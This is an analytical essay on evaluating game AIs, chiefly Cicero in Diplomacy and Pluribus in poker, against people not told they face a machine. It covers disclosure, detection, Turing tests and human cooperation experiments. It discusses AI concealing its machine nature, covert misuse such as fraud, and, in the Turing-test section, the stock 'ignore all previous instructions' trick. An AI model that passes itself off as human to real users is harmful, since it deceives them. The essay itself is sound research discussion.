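# Testing AI Systems in Games Against People Who Do Not Know They Face a Machine

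## What it means for an opponent to be unaware

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then move armies and fleets across a map of Europe. In forty online games between August and October 2022, six of the players were people and the seventh was Cicero, a program from Meta. Cicero wrote to the others in English, proposed joint moves and answered their proposals. Nobody had told the six that a program was in their particular game, as Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022).

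An unaware opponent is a person who plays against an AI system without being told that it is in the game. Games with such opponents can test social-strategic competence, which is skill at reaching one's goals in a game by predicting, persuading, allying with and deceiving other people. The rules of Diplomacy make this skill essential, while chess requires almost none of it.

### The rules and scoring of Diplomacy

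The players play as Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey, starting in 1901. Of the map's 75 regions, 34 are supply centres, which count as the score. Each power begins with three or four centres and an equal number of units. A power that gains centres may build more units in winter, which help it capture more centres, while a power that loses centres may have to disband units.

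Spring and autumn turns in Diplomacy have two stages. The players talk privately, one to one, about anything they like, and their promises are not binding. Then all seven submit their orders simultaneously. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighbouring region, or support another unit, including another player's. Fleets can also carry armies over water. If two units with equal support contest a region, usually neither gets in, so a power acting alone gains little territory. It needs a neighbour's support, but must commit its own orders before it can see whether that support came. Meta AI, Meta's research arm, compares the game to a combination of the board game Risk, poker and the television show Survivor. In another version, which players call "no-press" or "gunboat", the players cannot send each other messages.

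A player who reaches 18 centres, a majority, wins outright and takes the whole score. That is uncommon. In the supplement to the Cicero paper, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), writing for the same Meta team, explain that their games stopped at the end of the game year 1908 and that the players then divided the credit by the sum-of-squares score. This is a player's squared count of supply centres divided by the sum of all players' squared counts:

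$$\text{score}_i = \frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

Suppose a game ends with the seven powers on 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centres. The squares are 100, 64, 36, 25, 9, 4 and 0, which add up to 238. The leader holds 29% of the centres but gets 100/238, or 42%, of the score. The player on 5 centres holds slightly more than a seventh of the board but gets only 10.5%. A player's score also depends on how the other centres are divided among the rivals. With six rivals on four centres each, the same ten centres would score 100/196, or 51%.

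An equal share is one seventh, or 14.3%, which is the baseline for judging any Diplomacy result. Because the seven scores add up to 100%, if one player averages more than 14.3%, the other six must average less. Scores also depend on the scoring rule. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a common alternative, draw-size scoring, in which all the survivors of a drawn game share equally. Under that rule, the six survivors in the example would get 16.7% each, and the leader's eight-centre advantage over the weakest of them would not affect their scores.

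### Why the opponents are people

Letting programs play each other would be cheaper, but it may not show how well they play with people. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program can in principle learn a strategy from games against itself that no opponent beats on average. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that this guarantee no longer holds once players can cooperate, because copies of one program may settle on habits that work among themselves but make no sense to a human ally. The team had already seen this happen when a program that reached superhuman strength in two-player versions of silent Diplomacy did poorly in games with several people.

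*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) includes a small measurement of this drift. The trained agent scored higher against human-like programs when its candidate moves came from a model of human play that stayed fixed during training. Because the opponents were programs, this is indirect evidence about people. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports a tournament in which Diplodocus, a later program for the silent game, played against people.

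Conversation is even harder to judge without a human on the other end. Brown and colleagues ran simulated matches of 280 games each, with one program playing against six copies of another. Against six "imitation agents", which copied human moves and messages, Cicero scored 32.0%. It scored 35.8% with its filters against nonsensical messages switched off, and 50.4% with settings that made it send about four times as many messages. Brown and colleagues attribute this to a correlation the imitation agents had learned from human games, where a stream of friendly messages tends to go with friendly behaviour. Anyone who wrote to the agents often enough could therefore exploit them, and the content of the messages had no visible effect. Six copies of Cicero were harder to exploit, but sending them more messages made almost no difference to the score, so neither set of opponents could be used to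 measure how well Cicero wrote.

Researchers still test social skill among programs alone. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) uses Mafia, a game in which a secret minority tries to survive a series of votes while the majority tries to expel it. Mafia suits such tests because players can carry out their strategies only by talking. Ten language-model agents played, two of them as mafia, and the researchers compared how accurately one can pick out the mafia from these transcripts and from transcripts of human games. *MINDGAMES* (2026), an arena for language models, has a six-player version of the same game. These designs have no human players, so nobody is kept unaware of facing a machine. They also don't show how the same program would do with people. The Cicero simulations are a reason to be cautious about inferring this, although those bots used language models from 2022, and newer models may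 be harder to win over by sheer volume.

### Anonymity, disclosure and detection

Once people have joined the game, someone has to decide what to tell them. It is easy to confuse three different things when making that decision.

**Anonymity** means that players cannot see each other's usernames. In the games with Cicero, every player was anonymous. Anonymity hides people from one another as much as it hides a program, so the player of France cannot look up whether the player of Turkey has a record of breaking promises. A game can be anonymous even if no machine is playing, or if everyone knows that one is.

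**Disclosure** is what the testers or the site hosting the game tell players about the machine. Cicero played on the website webDiplomacy, which notified users that it had taken part in AI research and that certain game modes let people play against AI agents. The players heard nothing about the particular games Cicero joined until the research was over, when the team told all of them.

**Detection** occurs when a player correctly comes to believe that a given opponent is a machine. In a borderline example, a player mentioned in the chat after a game that they suspected one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot. Bakhtin and colleagues found no message sent during play that showed anyone believed they faced a program. In a clearer example, *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) had people guess which of their opponents were human. They scored the guesses with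 an F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when players both find most of the machines and seldom accuse a person. The score rose from 0.58 after the first movement turn to 0.81 by the end of the game.

Testers can control anonymity and disclosure, but not detection, which depends on the players and on how the program behaves. Players may fail to identify a machine they know is in the game, or work out that one is there without being told. "Unaware" is therefore a slightly misleading word, because it describes what players have been told, not what they suspect. A player who wondered about a bot after the game still counts as an unaware opponent.

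Disclosure comes in levels, and it helps to have a named test for each where one exists.

| What players hear about the machine | Are they unaware opponents? | A test at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Which player it is | No | Gray and colleagues: two leading players, each alone against six copies of SearchBot |
| That a machine is in the game, but not which player | No | Wongkamjan and colleagues: 24 games with Cicero |
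| Only a general notice that the site hosts AI research | Yes | Bakhtin and colleagues: Cicero's forty games |
| Nothing | Yes | None placed |

Gray and colleagues invited the first and second finishers of the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses in SearchBot, a program for silent Diplomacy. Copies of the program held every other seat at the board, so the players knew that all their opponents were machines. Contrary to a common belief, the professionals who faced the poker program Pluribus also knew which player was the machine. In the study by Wongkamjan and colleagues, two to four people played in each game and Cicero filled the remaining seats, so the players knew that they faced at least one program but had to work out which opponents were programs.

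The bottom row is empty because anonymity alone does not qualify a test for it. SearchBot also played 116 anonymous games against people on webDiplomacy, but "anonymous" here refers to usernames and does not show what the site had told its users about AI research by then.

The terms "blind play" and "unaware opponent" divide the cases in this table differently. In blind play, the testers do not tell the humans which player, if any, is a machine. A person who knows that a machine has joined the game, but not which player it is, is playing blind but is not an unaware opponent. The general notice on webDiplomacy is harder to classify. A careful user could reasonably have concluded from it either that a program might appear in any game on the site or that programs played only in the game modes set aside for them. The first reading would have made users more suspicious in ordinary games than the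 second.

### How this differs from a Turing test

The best-known test with a hidden machine is the one Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In its three-party form, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, and then decides which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this version with five-minute conversations in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to write like an introverted young person who uses slang, interrogators chose it over the actual human 73% of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot included to check whether the interrogators could tell a machine from a person at all, 23% of the time.

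A Turing test belongs at the table's second level of disclosure, because the judge knows that there is a machine but not which party it is. The judge's only task is to detect the machine, and the machine is scored on how often the judge fails. But nobody had asked the players in Cicero's forty games to look for a machine. They were trying to win supply centres, and the score measured how many they and the program ended up with.

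People behave differently when they do not know they might be facing a machine. In Jones and Bergen's study, interrogators asked outright in 19% of games whether a witness was human. They did best when they said something bizarre to see how the witness would respond, or tried a stock trick against language models, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. A Diplomacy player with five minutes to arrange an alliance has little reason to do either, and might lose the ally by trying.

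Passing unnoticed in a game is weaker evidence of humanlike conversation than passing a Turing test, because Turing test judges are actively trying to catch the machine. Even Turing tests have produced conflicting results. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) ran a three-player version without a time limit, and only one participant misidentified the machine. They used an older model than GPT-4.5, so the extra time alone may not explain the result. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2 passed in Finnish, with judges required to complete at least three rounds of questions before their final verdict. If results vary this much with the model and the set-up when judges have only to detect the machine, we can infer rather little from players who are busy with something else and don't mention noticing one.

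A Turing test does not measure whether a machine can achieve anything through the people it talks to. A program could fool every judge and still be a poor ally, or reveal itself in its first message and still win. Researchers can also run both kinds of test in the same session. In the study by Wongkamjan and colleagues, players tried to win their games and also recorded whether they thought each opposing power was human, which gave the researchers separate results for play and detection.

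## The argument for hiding the machine

Telling players that one of them is a machine takes a single line of text at the start of a game. The team behind Cicero left that line out deliberately, and their reasoning amounts to an argument with three premises:

1. People treat a partner they know to be a machine differently from one they believe to be a person.
2. In a game where players need allies, this difference changes the machine's score.
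3. The tester wants to know how well the machine does when people treat it as a person.

If all of this is true, a tester who tells players about the machine measures the wrong thing and should hide it instead. Many experiments bear on how people treat what they know is a machine, but there is much less evidence that this treatment changes scores in Diplomacy. The argument is most open to challenge on what a tester should want to know, which no experiment can settle.

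### How people treat a known machine

The simplest test is to keep a partner's behaviour the same and change only whether people believe the partner is human. *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (Sanfey and colleagues, 2003) did this with a game in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the split is rejected, neither player gets anything. Nineteen people in a brain scanner responded to ten offers from human partners, whom they had met beforehand, and ten from a computer. The experimenters had fixed the human partners' offers in advance, so both sets contained the same five even splits of $10 and the same five splits that left the responder with $1, $2 or $3. Participants accepted all the even splits, but they rejected the $1 and $2 offers significantly more often when they thought a person had made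 them. Unfair offers from people also produced more activity in the anterior insula, a brain region that other studies link to anger and disgust.

Machines that need people's cooperation do worse when people know they are machines. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player always scores higher by defecting, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play at least fifty rounds of this game with one partner. About half played with another human and half with a learning algorithm called S++. Within each half, the experimenters told roughly half the participants the truth about their partner and told the rest the opposite. This design separates the effect of how the partner behaves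 from the effect of what people think it is, which an ordinary comparison of humans and machines mixes together.

Averaged over both labels, people cooperated slightly more with S++ (46%) than with other humans (41%). But the machine label lowered cooperation with S++ by about ten percentage points. People cooperated more with S++ than with actual humans when they thought it was human, and less when they knew it was a machine. The latter gap closed only after many rounds, because cooperation between humans had declined by then. The label made no significant difference to people's first move, but it did in the second and third rounds, regardless of how the partner had played up to that point, and the effect had not disappeared by round fifty. Another 190 participants first read a note saying that people do better if they treat the bot like a human, but the note made little difference to their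 behavior.

March reviewed 90 experiments with computer players in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and found that people act more selfishly and more rationally with a computer than with a person, and can often exploit the computer. This helps reconcile the two experiments above. Accepting $1 from a computer is rational, since the alternative is nothing, and defecting against a computer is selfish. In both cases, people seem to drop the social feelings they would have towards a person. That helps a machine that makes low offers but hurts one that needs an ally.

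The review came out before people had much contact with language models, so its findings may no longer hold. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) ran five two-player games with 2,905 people. In some pairs, ChatGPT decided for one participant, who still received the winnings, so anyone who treated ChatGPT badly was taking money from a real person. Players who could see who was deciding made one choice in case it was a person and one in case it was ChatGPT.

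| Game | What the figures count | A person decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | Players who trusted their partner | 74% | 62% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Players who cooperated | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt, where cooperating pays best but only if both do it | Players who cooperated | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game, where both must pick the same option | Players who made the most common choice | 69% | 60% |

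In the fifth game, the ultimatum game, players offered about 6% less when ChatGPT would decide whether to accept. They also demanded slightly more from ChatGPT than from a person to accept an offer, the reverse of what Sanfey and colleagues found, possibly because ChatGPT's share went to somebody, while nobody benefited from the computer's share in the older experiment.

A much smaller experiment had a similar result. *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had 30 people play the prisoner's dilemma against the same GPT-4 Turbo agent under three labels. Participants cooperated in 54.0% of rounds when the agent was labelled a human, 47.7% when it was labelled correctly and 47.5% when it was labelled a rule-based program. They also took about 14% longer to decide when they believed they were playing a person. The sample is too small to measure the gap in cooperation precisely,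 and men accounted for most of it.

People may also overrate a machine. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a guessing game in groups of three. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the group's average wins £3. If everyone reasons it through and expects the others to do so too, everyone picks zero. The students' average choice was 29 against two fellow students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Those who picked zero against the models said they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate. But both models, already old versions at the time, picked 50.

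Not every experiment finds a penalty. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 students in China exchange messages with a partner before each round of the prisoner's dilemma. The machine partners were GPT-4 agents with one of three personas. Selfish agents and agents designed to help the other player both got much less cooperation than human partners did. But "fair" agents, which considered both players' interests and gave slightly more weight to their own, got about as much cooperation as humans, even from students who knew they were playing with a machine.

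This result is weaker evidence against the first premise than it looks. The fair agents differed from the human partners in behaviour as well as label. They reached agreements to cooperate more often than two humans did, and students rated them as more trustworthy than people. Yet students broke their promises to these agents more often than their promises to each other. The agents' good behaviour may have offset the label's negative effect. Testing this would require falsely labelling a fair agent as human, as Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues did with S++. Wang and colleagues did not do that, but they ran a version in which students knew only that their partners were "intelligent machines or humans", and the main results stayed the same.

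*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025) compares 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States in one-round versions of the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. The Japanese participants cooperated with AI agents as much as with humans, while the Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with humans.

People tend to treat a player differently when they know it is a machine, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the game, the machine's conduct and who is playing. This variation supports concealment because it makes the effect of disclosure hard to correct for. If disclosure always lowered the machine's score by ten points, a tester could disclose the machine and add the ten points back. Nobody knows the right correction for seven-player Diplomacy on a website with users from many countries.

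### From different treatment to a different score

Treating a machine differently from a person does not always affect the result. In the guessing game, once both models had picked 50, any number below 50 won the prize, so a student who picked 23 because the opponents were machines earned as much as one who picked 29. Likewise, a program with an ideal strategy for a purely competitive two-player game will not lose on average, whatever its opponent feels about playing a machine.

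Diplomacy offers no such protection. Two neighbours who agree to attack a power first can usually cripple it, however well it plays. The scoring rule then magnifies the damage. Suppose a program would have won a game that ended with the powers on 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centres. If it instead loses two centres to the second-placed power because the other players are suspicious of it, it drops to second and its score falls from 42% to 27%.

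In the supplement to their paper, Bakhtin and colleagues give two reasons for not disclosing Cicero. They wanted to see how well it could pass as a human in a blind setting, which would be a reason for concealment even if disclosure had no effect on the score. They also expected disclosure to make it harder to evaluate Cicero fairly, because players who knew about the program would try to work out which power it was playing and then lean towards or against cooperating with it. The team thought this especially likely in a study comparing humans with AI.

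Their evidence comes from an earlier experiment with silent Diplomacy. Some players commented that they had tried to identify the program in order to attack it, though they often could not tell it from the other players. Bakhtin and colleagues do not report how many players did this or whether it changed any scores, so it is only an anecdote. Still, this behavior is more hostile than that in the laboratory experiments, where participants who knew they were playing S++ cooperated somewhat less with it. A Diplomacy player who guessed wrong may also have attacked another person by mistake. Conversation would probably make the program easier to identify, since the players whom Wongkamjan and colleagues asked to identify Cicero did so fairly accurately by the end of the game.

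Hostility can also change how the machine plays. S++ has a setting called an aspiration level, the payoff below which it starts to try other strategies. The level starts at 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and falls as the partner defects. The lower it gets, the less S++ tries to establish cooperation. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that the level fell further when people knew they were playing a bot. A tester who disclosed that S++ was a bot would therefore see less cooperation from both the program and the people than a tester who concealed it. It is unclear how far this applies to Cicero, but any program that adapts to its partners could be affected similarly.

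Bakhtin and colleagues were careful to say "towards or against". A disclosed machine might attract allies who expect it to be competent or are curious about it. That would spoil the measurement just as much as hostility would, because the score would still depend on players' opinions of machines as well as the program's skill.

Results from Dvorak and colleagues suggest that testers could announce that machines take part, as long as they don't reveal which players are machines. The researchers also tested people who knew that ChatGPT might be deciding for their partner but could not tell whether it was. These people thought it quite likely that their partner had handed over the decision, but they behaved much as they did towards a person. On an index of how far players' choices raised payoffs, they scored 0.71, against 0.69 for choices aimed at a known human and 0.65 for choices aimed at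 ChatGPT.

It is unclear whether this would carry over to Diplomacy. The participants in that experiment could do nothing about their uncertainty, but a Diplomacy player has eight game years of private conversation in which to look for the machine, and something to gain from finding it. The players of silent Diplomacy who hunted for the program did so without being told which player it was. On this evidence, testers have a strong reason to hide which player is the machine and a weaker one to hide that a machine is playing.

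### What the tester wants to know

Suppose two testers want to know whether S++ is better than a person at getting people to cooperate. One hides the fact that S++ is a machine and finds that it is better. The other discloses that fact and finds that S++ is worse for much of the game. Both results are correct, and they differ because the testers used different conditions. Which conditions are right depends on how the testers plan to use the answer, and the data can't settle that.

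If people will know that they are dealing with a machine, the blind score is the wrong one to use. Wang and colleagues mention that Walmart already uses agents made by Pactum to negotiate with suppliers. If the suppliers know that they are negotiating with software, a test in which they don't know will probably overstate how well the agents perform. It could also understate their performance. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that people may find it easier to give negative feedback to a bot, because neither side will be embarrassed.

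The same difficulty arises from the Cicero team's discussion of misuse. The team lists several safeguards for researchers to study before anyone deploys such technology, including rules that would require bots to identify themselves in commercial and political settings. Where such a rule applied, a product that obeyed it would never deal with people who did not know it was a machine, as Cicero did in its forty games.

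Tests that disclose the machine would probably underestimate the danger of covert use. Bakhtin and colleagues give the example of a program that talks someone out of their money. A fraudster will not tell the victim that they are talking to a machine, but participants in a test with disclosure would know, and the program could look harmless simply because they were on their guard. To measure what a system can do to unsuspecting people, testers need participants who do not suspect a machine, or something very close to that. Whether testers may put people in this position without asking first is a separate question about consent.

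An AI system can pass for a person without doing anything malicious. Google's Duplex, a telephone assistant that booked restaurants and appointments, imitated human hesitations so well that the people it called could take it for a person. Critics found this deceptive and called for such systems to identify themselves. A blind test would have been appropriate for Duplex as Google first showed it, but not for a version that identified itself as a machine at the start of each call.

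A better defence of the third premise does not depend on any later use. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare hiding a bot to the blind auditions of major orchestras, where a screen hides musicians from the jury to remove a prejudice unrelated to their playing. A tester may likewise want to compare a program with human players on equal terms, and the terms are unequal if everyone else in the game attacks the program because it is labelled a machine. This seems right for a claim that a program plays at human level, which is the claim in the title of the Cicero paper.

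The comparison with auditions is limited because a violinist sounds the same with or without the screen, while social-strategic competence consists partly of getting cooperation from people who have reasons to withhold it. A human player with a reputation for treachery also has to overcome distrust. A program that can win allies only while they mistake it for a person lacks part of this skill, and a blind test cannot detect this weakness. Fairness to the program does not justify ignoring it. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues themselves say that discrimination against machines is not a serious problem in the way that discrimination against groups of people is.

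Testers of openly used systems, however, need to do more than disclose the machine. Players who know they are in a contest between humans and AI may gang up on the program to defend human honour, or go easy on it to see what it does. A supplier negotiating with a company's software has no such motive and mostly wants a good price. Part of the reaction that the Cicero team feared was a reaction to the study, and it would also distort predictions about open use. An open test is closer to open use than a blind test only if the people in it have similar things to gain.

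### Opponents who study the system

Even a tester who has good reason to want the blind score learns little from it about opponents who study a system in order to beat it. Game theorists use the term exploitability for the weakness that such opponents could find. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* contains a definition for a full set of strategies, one for each player. Write $V_i(\pi)$ for the score that player $i$ can expect when everyone follows the set $\pi$. Exploitability is then the most that any single player could gain by switching to a different strategy $\pi_i'$ while the others carry on as before:

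$$\varepsilon = \max_{i}\,\max_{\pi_i'}\,\bigl[\,V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi)\,\bigr]$$

Here $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the strategies of the other players. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.10, some player could add ten percentage points to their share of the score by switching strategies. To find that better strategy, the player has to know how the others play, so exploitability describes the worst case, an opponent with perfect knowledge. The definition allows only one player to switch at a time, so it leaves out a danger specific to games like Diplomacy, where two players who both understood the machine's habits could plan an attack together.

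A blind score, by contrast, is an average over whoever happened to be playing. Unaware opponents have no particular reason to look for a program's habits, and in anonymous games they could not recognise the program in a later game even if they had noticed some. A program can therefore score well against them and still have a weakness that a prepared opponent would exploit every time. The obvious example is predictability, because Diplomacy players submit their orders simultaneously and strong players usually have to randomise theirs to keep others from guessing them.

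A researcher on the Cicero team answered this objection in an online discussion. Critics had pointed to a demonstration video in which a person knowingly plays against six Cicero agents and wins. The researcher replied that the team had not intended Cicero for that setting or evaluated it there. They had intended it for anonymous games with a large pool of possible players, in which people do not necessarily know which player is a bot or whether their game has one. In such a game it is reasonable to assume that anyone you betray may take revenge, so Cicero benefits from a reputation for retaliating without having to demonstrate that it does.

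The author added that anonymity is built into Cicero's planning. A number called lambda sets how closely a player sticks to typical human moves, and players with lower values focus more on the score. Cicero plays with one low value, but it plans as if the other players know only the range of values it might be using. If everyone knew from the start which player was the bot, the team would have to change that assumption. According to the author, Cicero would then vary its moves much more and be harder to exploit.

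This is a good answer to the claim that the video refutes the forty-game result, because the two settings differ in the respect that the program's design depends on. It also narrows the result, because Cicero's protection against betrayal comes from the human players in the pool, who do retaliate. That protection would presumably weaken if programs like Cicero became common and regular players learned that some opponents do not retaliate. The less exploitable version did not play the forty games, so their score is no evidence of how it would do. To measure exploitability, testers have to tell skilled players what they are facing and let them look for weaknesses, as Gray and colleagues did with SearchBot.

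## Pluribus, whose opponents knew which player was the machine

Pluribus is a poker program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University with Facebook AI, now Meta AI. The professionals it beat at six-player poker in 2019 also knew which player was the machine. Brown and Sandholm (2019) write in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, "We made no effort to mask the identity of Pluribus." Many people believe that the professionals did not know, probably because they played under aliases, but the aliases only hid the humans from each other.

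### What the professionals knew

Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* states that participants were not told who else was taking part, and that each kept one alias throughout. The main article does not say whether the players could tell which of them was the machine, so a reader who skips the supplement could easily conclude that Pluribus was hidden too.

Although the researchers made no effort to hide the machine, neither document records that they announced it to the groups of five professionals who played against one copy of Pluribus. It would still have been hard to miss. Michael Gagliano, one of the professionals, told Facebook AI (2019) that humans simply do not make several of its plays, especially its choices of bet size. Its timing may also have stood out, because it normally took its first-round actions from a strategy it had computed in advance, whereas later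 rounds required a fresh search that lasted between 1 and 33 seconds.

When one professional played five copies of Pluribus, the player knew that every opponent was the machine. Darren Elias, who played in this format, describes it in WJCT's *Bet On The Bot* as "just me and then five versions of this AI poker bot". The researchers had also told these players that Pluribus would not change its strategy based on how long they took to decide.

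The aliases made it harder for friends at the same table to favour each other. Brown and Sandholm also asked the professionals not to collude, try to identify the other participants or mention the experiment to anyone while it was going on. Unlike in Cicero's games, each player kept the same alias, so the professionals could learn how each opponent tended to play and use that the next day.

### The two formats

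In no-limit Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages over four rounds of betting. A player can give up the hand (fold), match the highest bet (call), or raise it. Before the cards are dealt, two players must put in fixed bets called blinds. In these matches the larger one, the big blind, was $100 in play money, and everyone began every hand with $10,000.

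For the first format, the researchers recruited thirteen professionals, each of whom had won at least $1 million at poker. On each of twelve days, five of them played against one copy of Pluribus, for a total of 10,000 hands. The professionals shared a fixed pool of $50,000, and each earned between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand depending on results. As a group, they therefore earned the same whether they beat Pluribus or lost to it.

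In the second format, Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. Each received $2,000, and the one who did better against the program received another $2,000. The copies could not team up against the human, because Pluribus plays a fixed strategy and has no information about who its opponents are.

### How large the win was

Poker researchers measure results in milli-big-blinds per game (mbb/game). A "game" is a single hand, and a milli-big-blind is a thousandth of the big blind, or 10 cents here. Pluribus won about 48 mbb/game in the first format, or $4.80 a hand. Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker* reports this as about $480 per 100 hands and quotes Brown as saying that elite professionals hope to beat weaker players by roughly that much.

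Over 10,000 hands the win comes to 477 big blinds, which is less than five of the stacks that players start each hand with. A few lucky hands could produce that much. To remove some of the luck, Brown and Sandholm adapted a method that Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *AIVAT*, had developed. It applies whenever the deal, or Pluribus's own randomised strategy, selects one option from several with known probabilities. AIVAT starts with a rough estimate of what each option is worth. It then subtracts the estimate for the option that came up and adds the average estimate across all the options:

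$$\text{adjusted result} = \hat v(a^*) - \tilde v(a^*) + \sum_a \sigma(a)\,\tilde v(a)$$

Here $a^*$ is the option that came up, $\hat v(a^*)$ is what Pluribus then won, $\tilde v$ is the estimate and $\sigma(a)$ is the probability of option $a$. If Pluribus wins $500 with cards that have an estimated value of $300, and the average deal is worth nothing, the adjusted result is $200. Over many hands the two added terms cancel out, so bad estimates make the method less useful but do not favour either side. Burch and colleagues point out that players therefore cannot improve their adjusted scores by playing to suit the method, which matters when they know they are in a test.

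AIVAT also averages over all the cards Pluribus could have been holding, since the program works out how it would play each of them. Brown and Sandholm say the method cuts variance by a factor of about nine in practice, which reduces the standard error to about a third. Without it, they would have needed roughly 90,000 hands for the same precision.

| Match | Hands | Pluribus's win rate (mbb/game) | Standard error | Win rate in standard errors | One-tailed p-value |
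|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals, one Pluribus | 10,000 | 47.7 | 25.0 | 1.9 | 0.028 |
| One professional, five copies (both players) | 10,000 | 32.7 | 14.9 | 2.2 | 0.014 |
| Elias alone | 5,000 | 40.2 | 21.9 | 1.8 | 0.033 |
| Ferguson alone | 5,000 | 25.2 | 20.2 | 1.2 | 0.106 |

Pluribus's win rate was 1.9 standard errors above zero, which is good but not overwhelming evidence that it was better than its opponents. A program that only broke even in the long run would do at least this well by luck about 2.8% of the time. That figure comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only luck in Pluribus's favour. A two-tailed test would give about 5.6%, just missing the usual 5% threshold, and the ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 97 mbb/game. The one-tailed test is defensible because the researchers were asking whether Pluribus was profitable. Still, the result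 is much less certain than the one for Libratus, their earlier two-player program, for which Sandholm and Brown (2017) give a p-value of 0.0002.

Small changes in the data can also move the result. The professionals played 13 more hands than planned, and including those hands raises the win rate to 50.9 mbb/game. If the standard error stays at 25, that win rate gives a p-value of 0.021, which may be why Facebook AI reports 0.021 instead of 0.028.

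Facebook AI also reports a third solo match, which finished too late for the article. Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best player in the world at this form of poker, lost by 5 mbb/game with a standard error of 10, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. With Loeliger included, the three humans lost by an average of 23 mbb/game.

### Why disclosure costs little in poker

The argument for hiding that Cicero was a machine is that a Diplomacy player needs other players' help, and they may refuse to help a machine. Pluribus did not need an ally to win a pot. Poker players do not negotiate during a hand, and the rules forbid collusion. A professional who resented Pluribus therefore had no help to withhold. They could call its bets more often or try to bluff it, but they would lose chips if those were bad plays.

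The pay scheme also gave the professionals no reason to single out Pluribus unless it was the weakest player at the table, because chips won from it improved a player's results as much as chips won from another professional.

Disclosure could still have affected the score. In six-player poker, two players can hurt a third by going easy on each other, even without agreeing to, and aliases do not rule this out. People may also play differently against a machine. Brown and Sandholm suggest that Ferguson may have lost less than Elias partly because he played conservatively and tended to fold in difficult situations he did not recognise. Other players might have lost money by making odd bets to see how the program responded. Players going easy on each other would make Pluribus look worse than it is, and odd bets would make it look better, so it is unclear which way disclosure biased the result,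 if it did. But Pluribus could win without its opponents' cooperation, so the effect is probably much smaller than in Diplomacy.

### How much the professionals could probe

Disclosure had this small drawback, but it made the match a test of exploitability, which blind play largely misses. A player who knows that an opponent is a fixed program can repeat the same unusual bet to see how it reacts. Any weakness this exposes will still be there in later sessions.

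Opponents had good reason to probe Pluribus for weaknesses. The guarantee that protects an ideal strategy in a two-player game does not hold with six players. Brown and Sandholm note that people had learned to beat programs at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 after playing them more. Pluribus also used a technique called unsafe search, in which it estimated what cards its opponents might hold by assuming they had played as it would have. According to the supplement, unsafe search can produce highly exploitable strategies in some cases, although Pluribus used a modified form designed to reduce the risk.

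Facebook AI says that the matches gave the experts "ample time to search for weaknesses and adapt", which is more plausible for some of them than for others. In the first format, each professional played between 488 and 9,121 hands, with a median of 2,560. At the usual pace of about 180 hands an hour across four tables, that is less than 3 hours for the least active player, about 14 hours for the median player and about 51 hours for the most active. Most of those hands also revealed little about the program because, according to the supplement, Pluribus was only minimally involved in them.

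The professionals could not learn much from their results either. After a modest correction for luck, the most active player's win rate still had a standard error of 86 mbb/game. A new tactic would have had to gain well over 100 mbb/game, several times Pluribus's own win rate, to stand out from chance. The players also did not see their corrected results until the experiment was over. They could still have noticed patterns in how Pluribus bet, but it randomised its play and balanced its actions across all the hands it might hold. Ferguson said afterwards that it was "really hard to pin him down on any kind of hand".

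Brown and Sandholm argue that Pluribus's fairly steady performance over the twelve days suggests that the humans could not find weaknesses to exploit. The data are too noisy to support this strongly. If the standard error for all 10,000 hands is 25 mbb/game, it is about 35 for each half and 50 for the difference between the halves. Pluribus's win rate could have fallen by almost 100 mbb/game in the second half, from very high to roughly break-even, without the change being statistically significant.

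The solo matches gave players a better chance to probe Pluribus, because it was every opponent in every hand. Elias and Ferguson each had 5,000 hands to study it, and both finished behind. Even so, earlier matches were longer. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands against the two-player program Claudico over thirteen days, an average of 20,000 each, according to Burch and colleagues.

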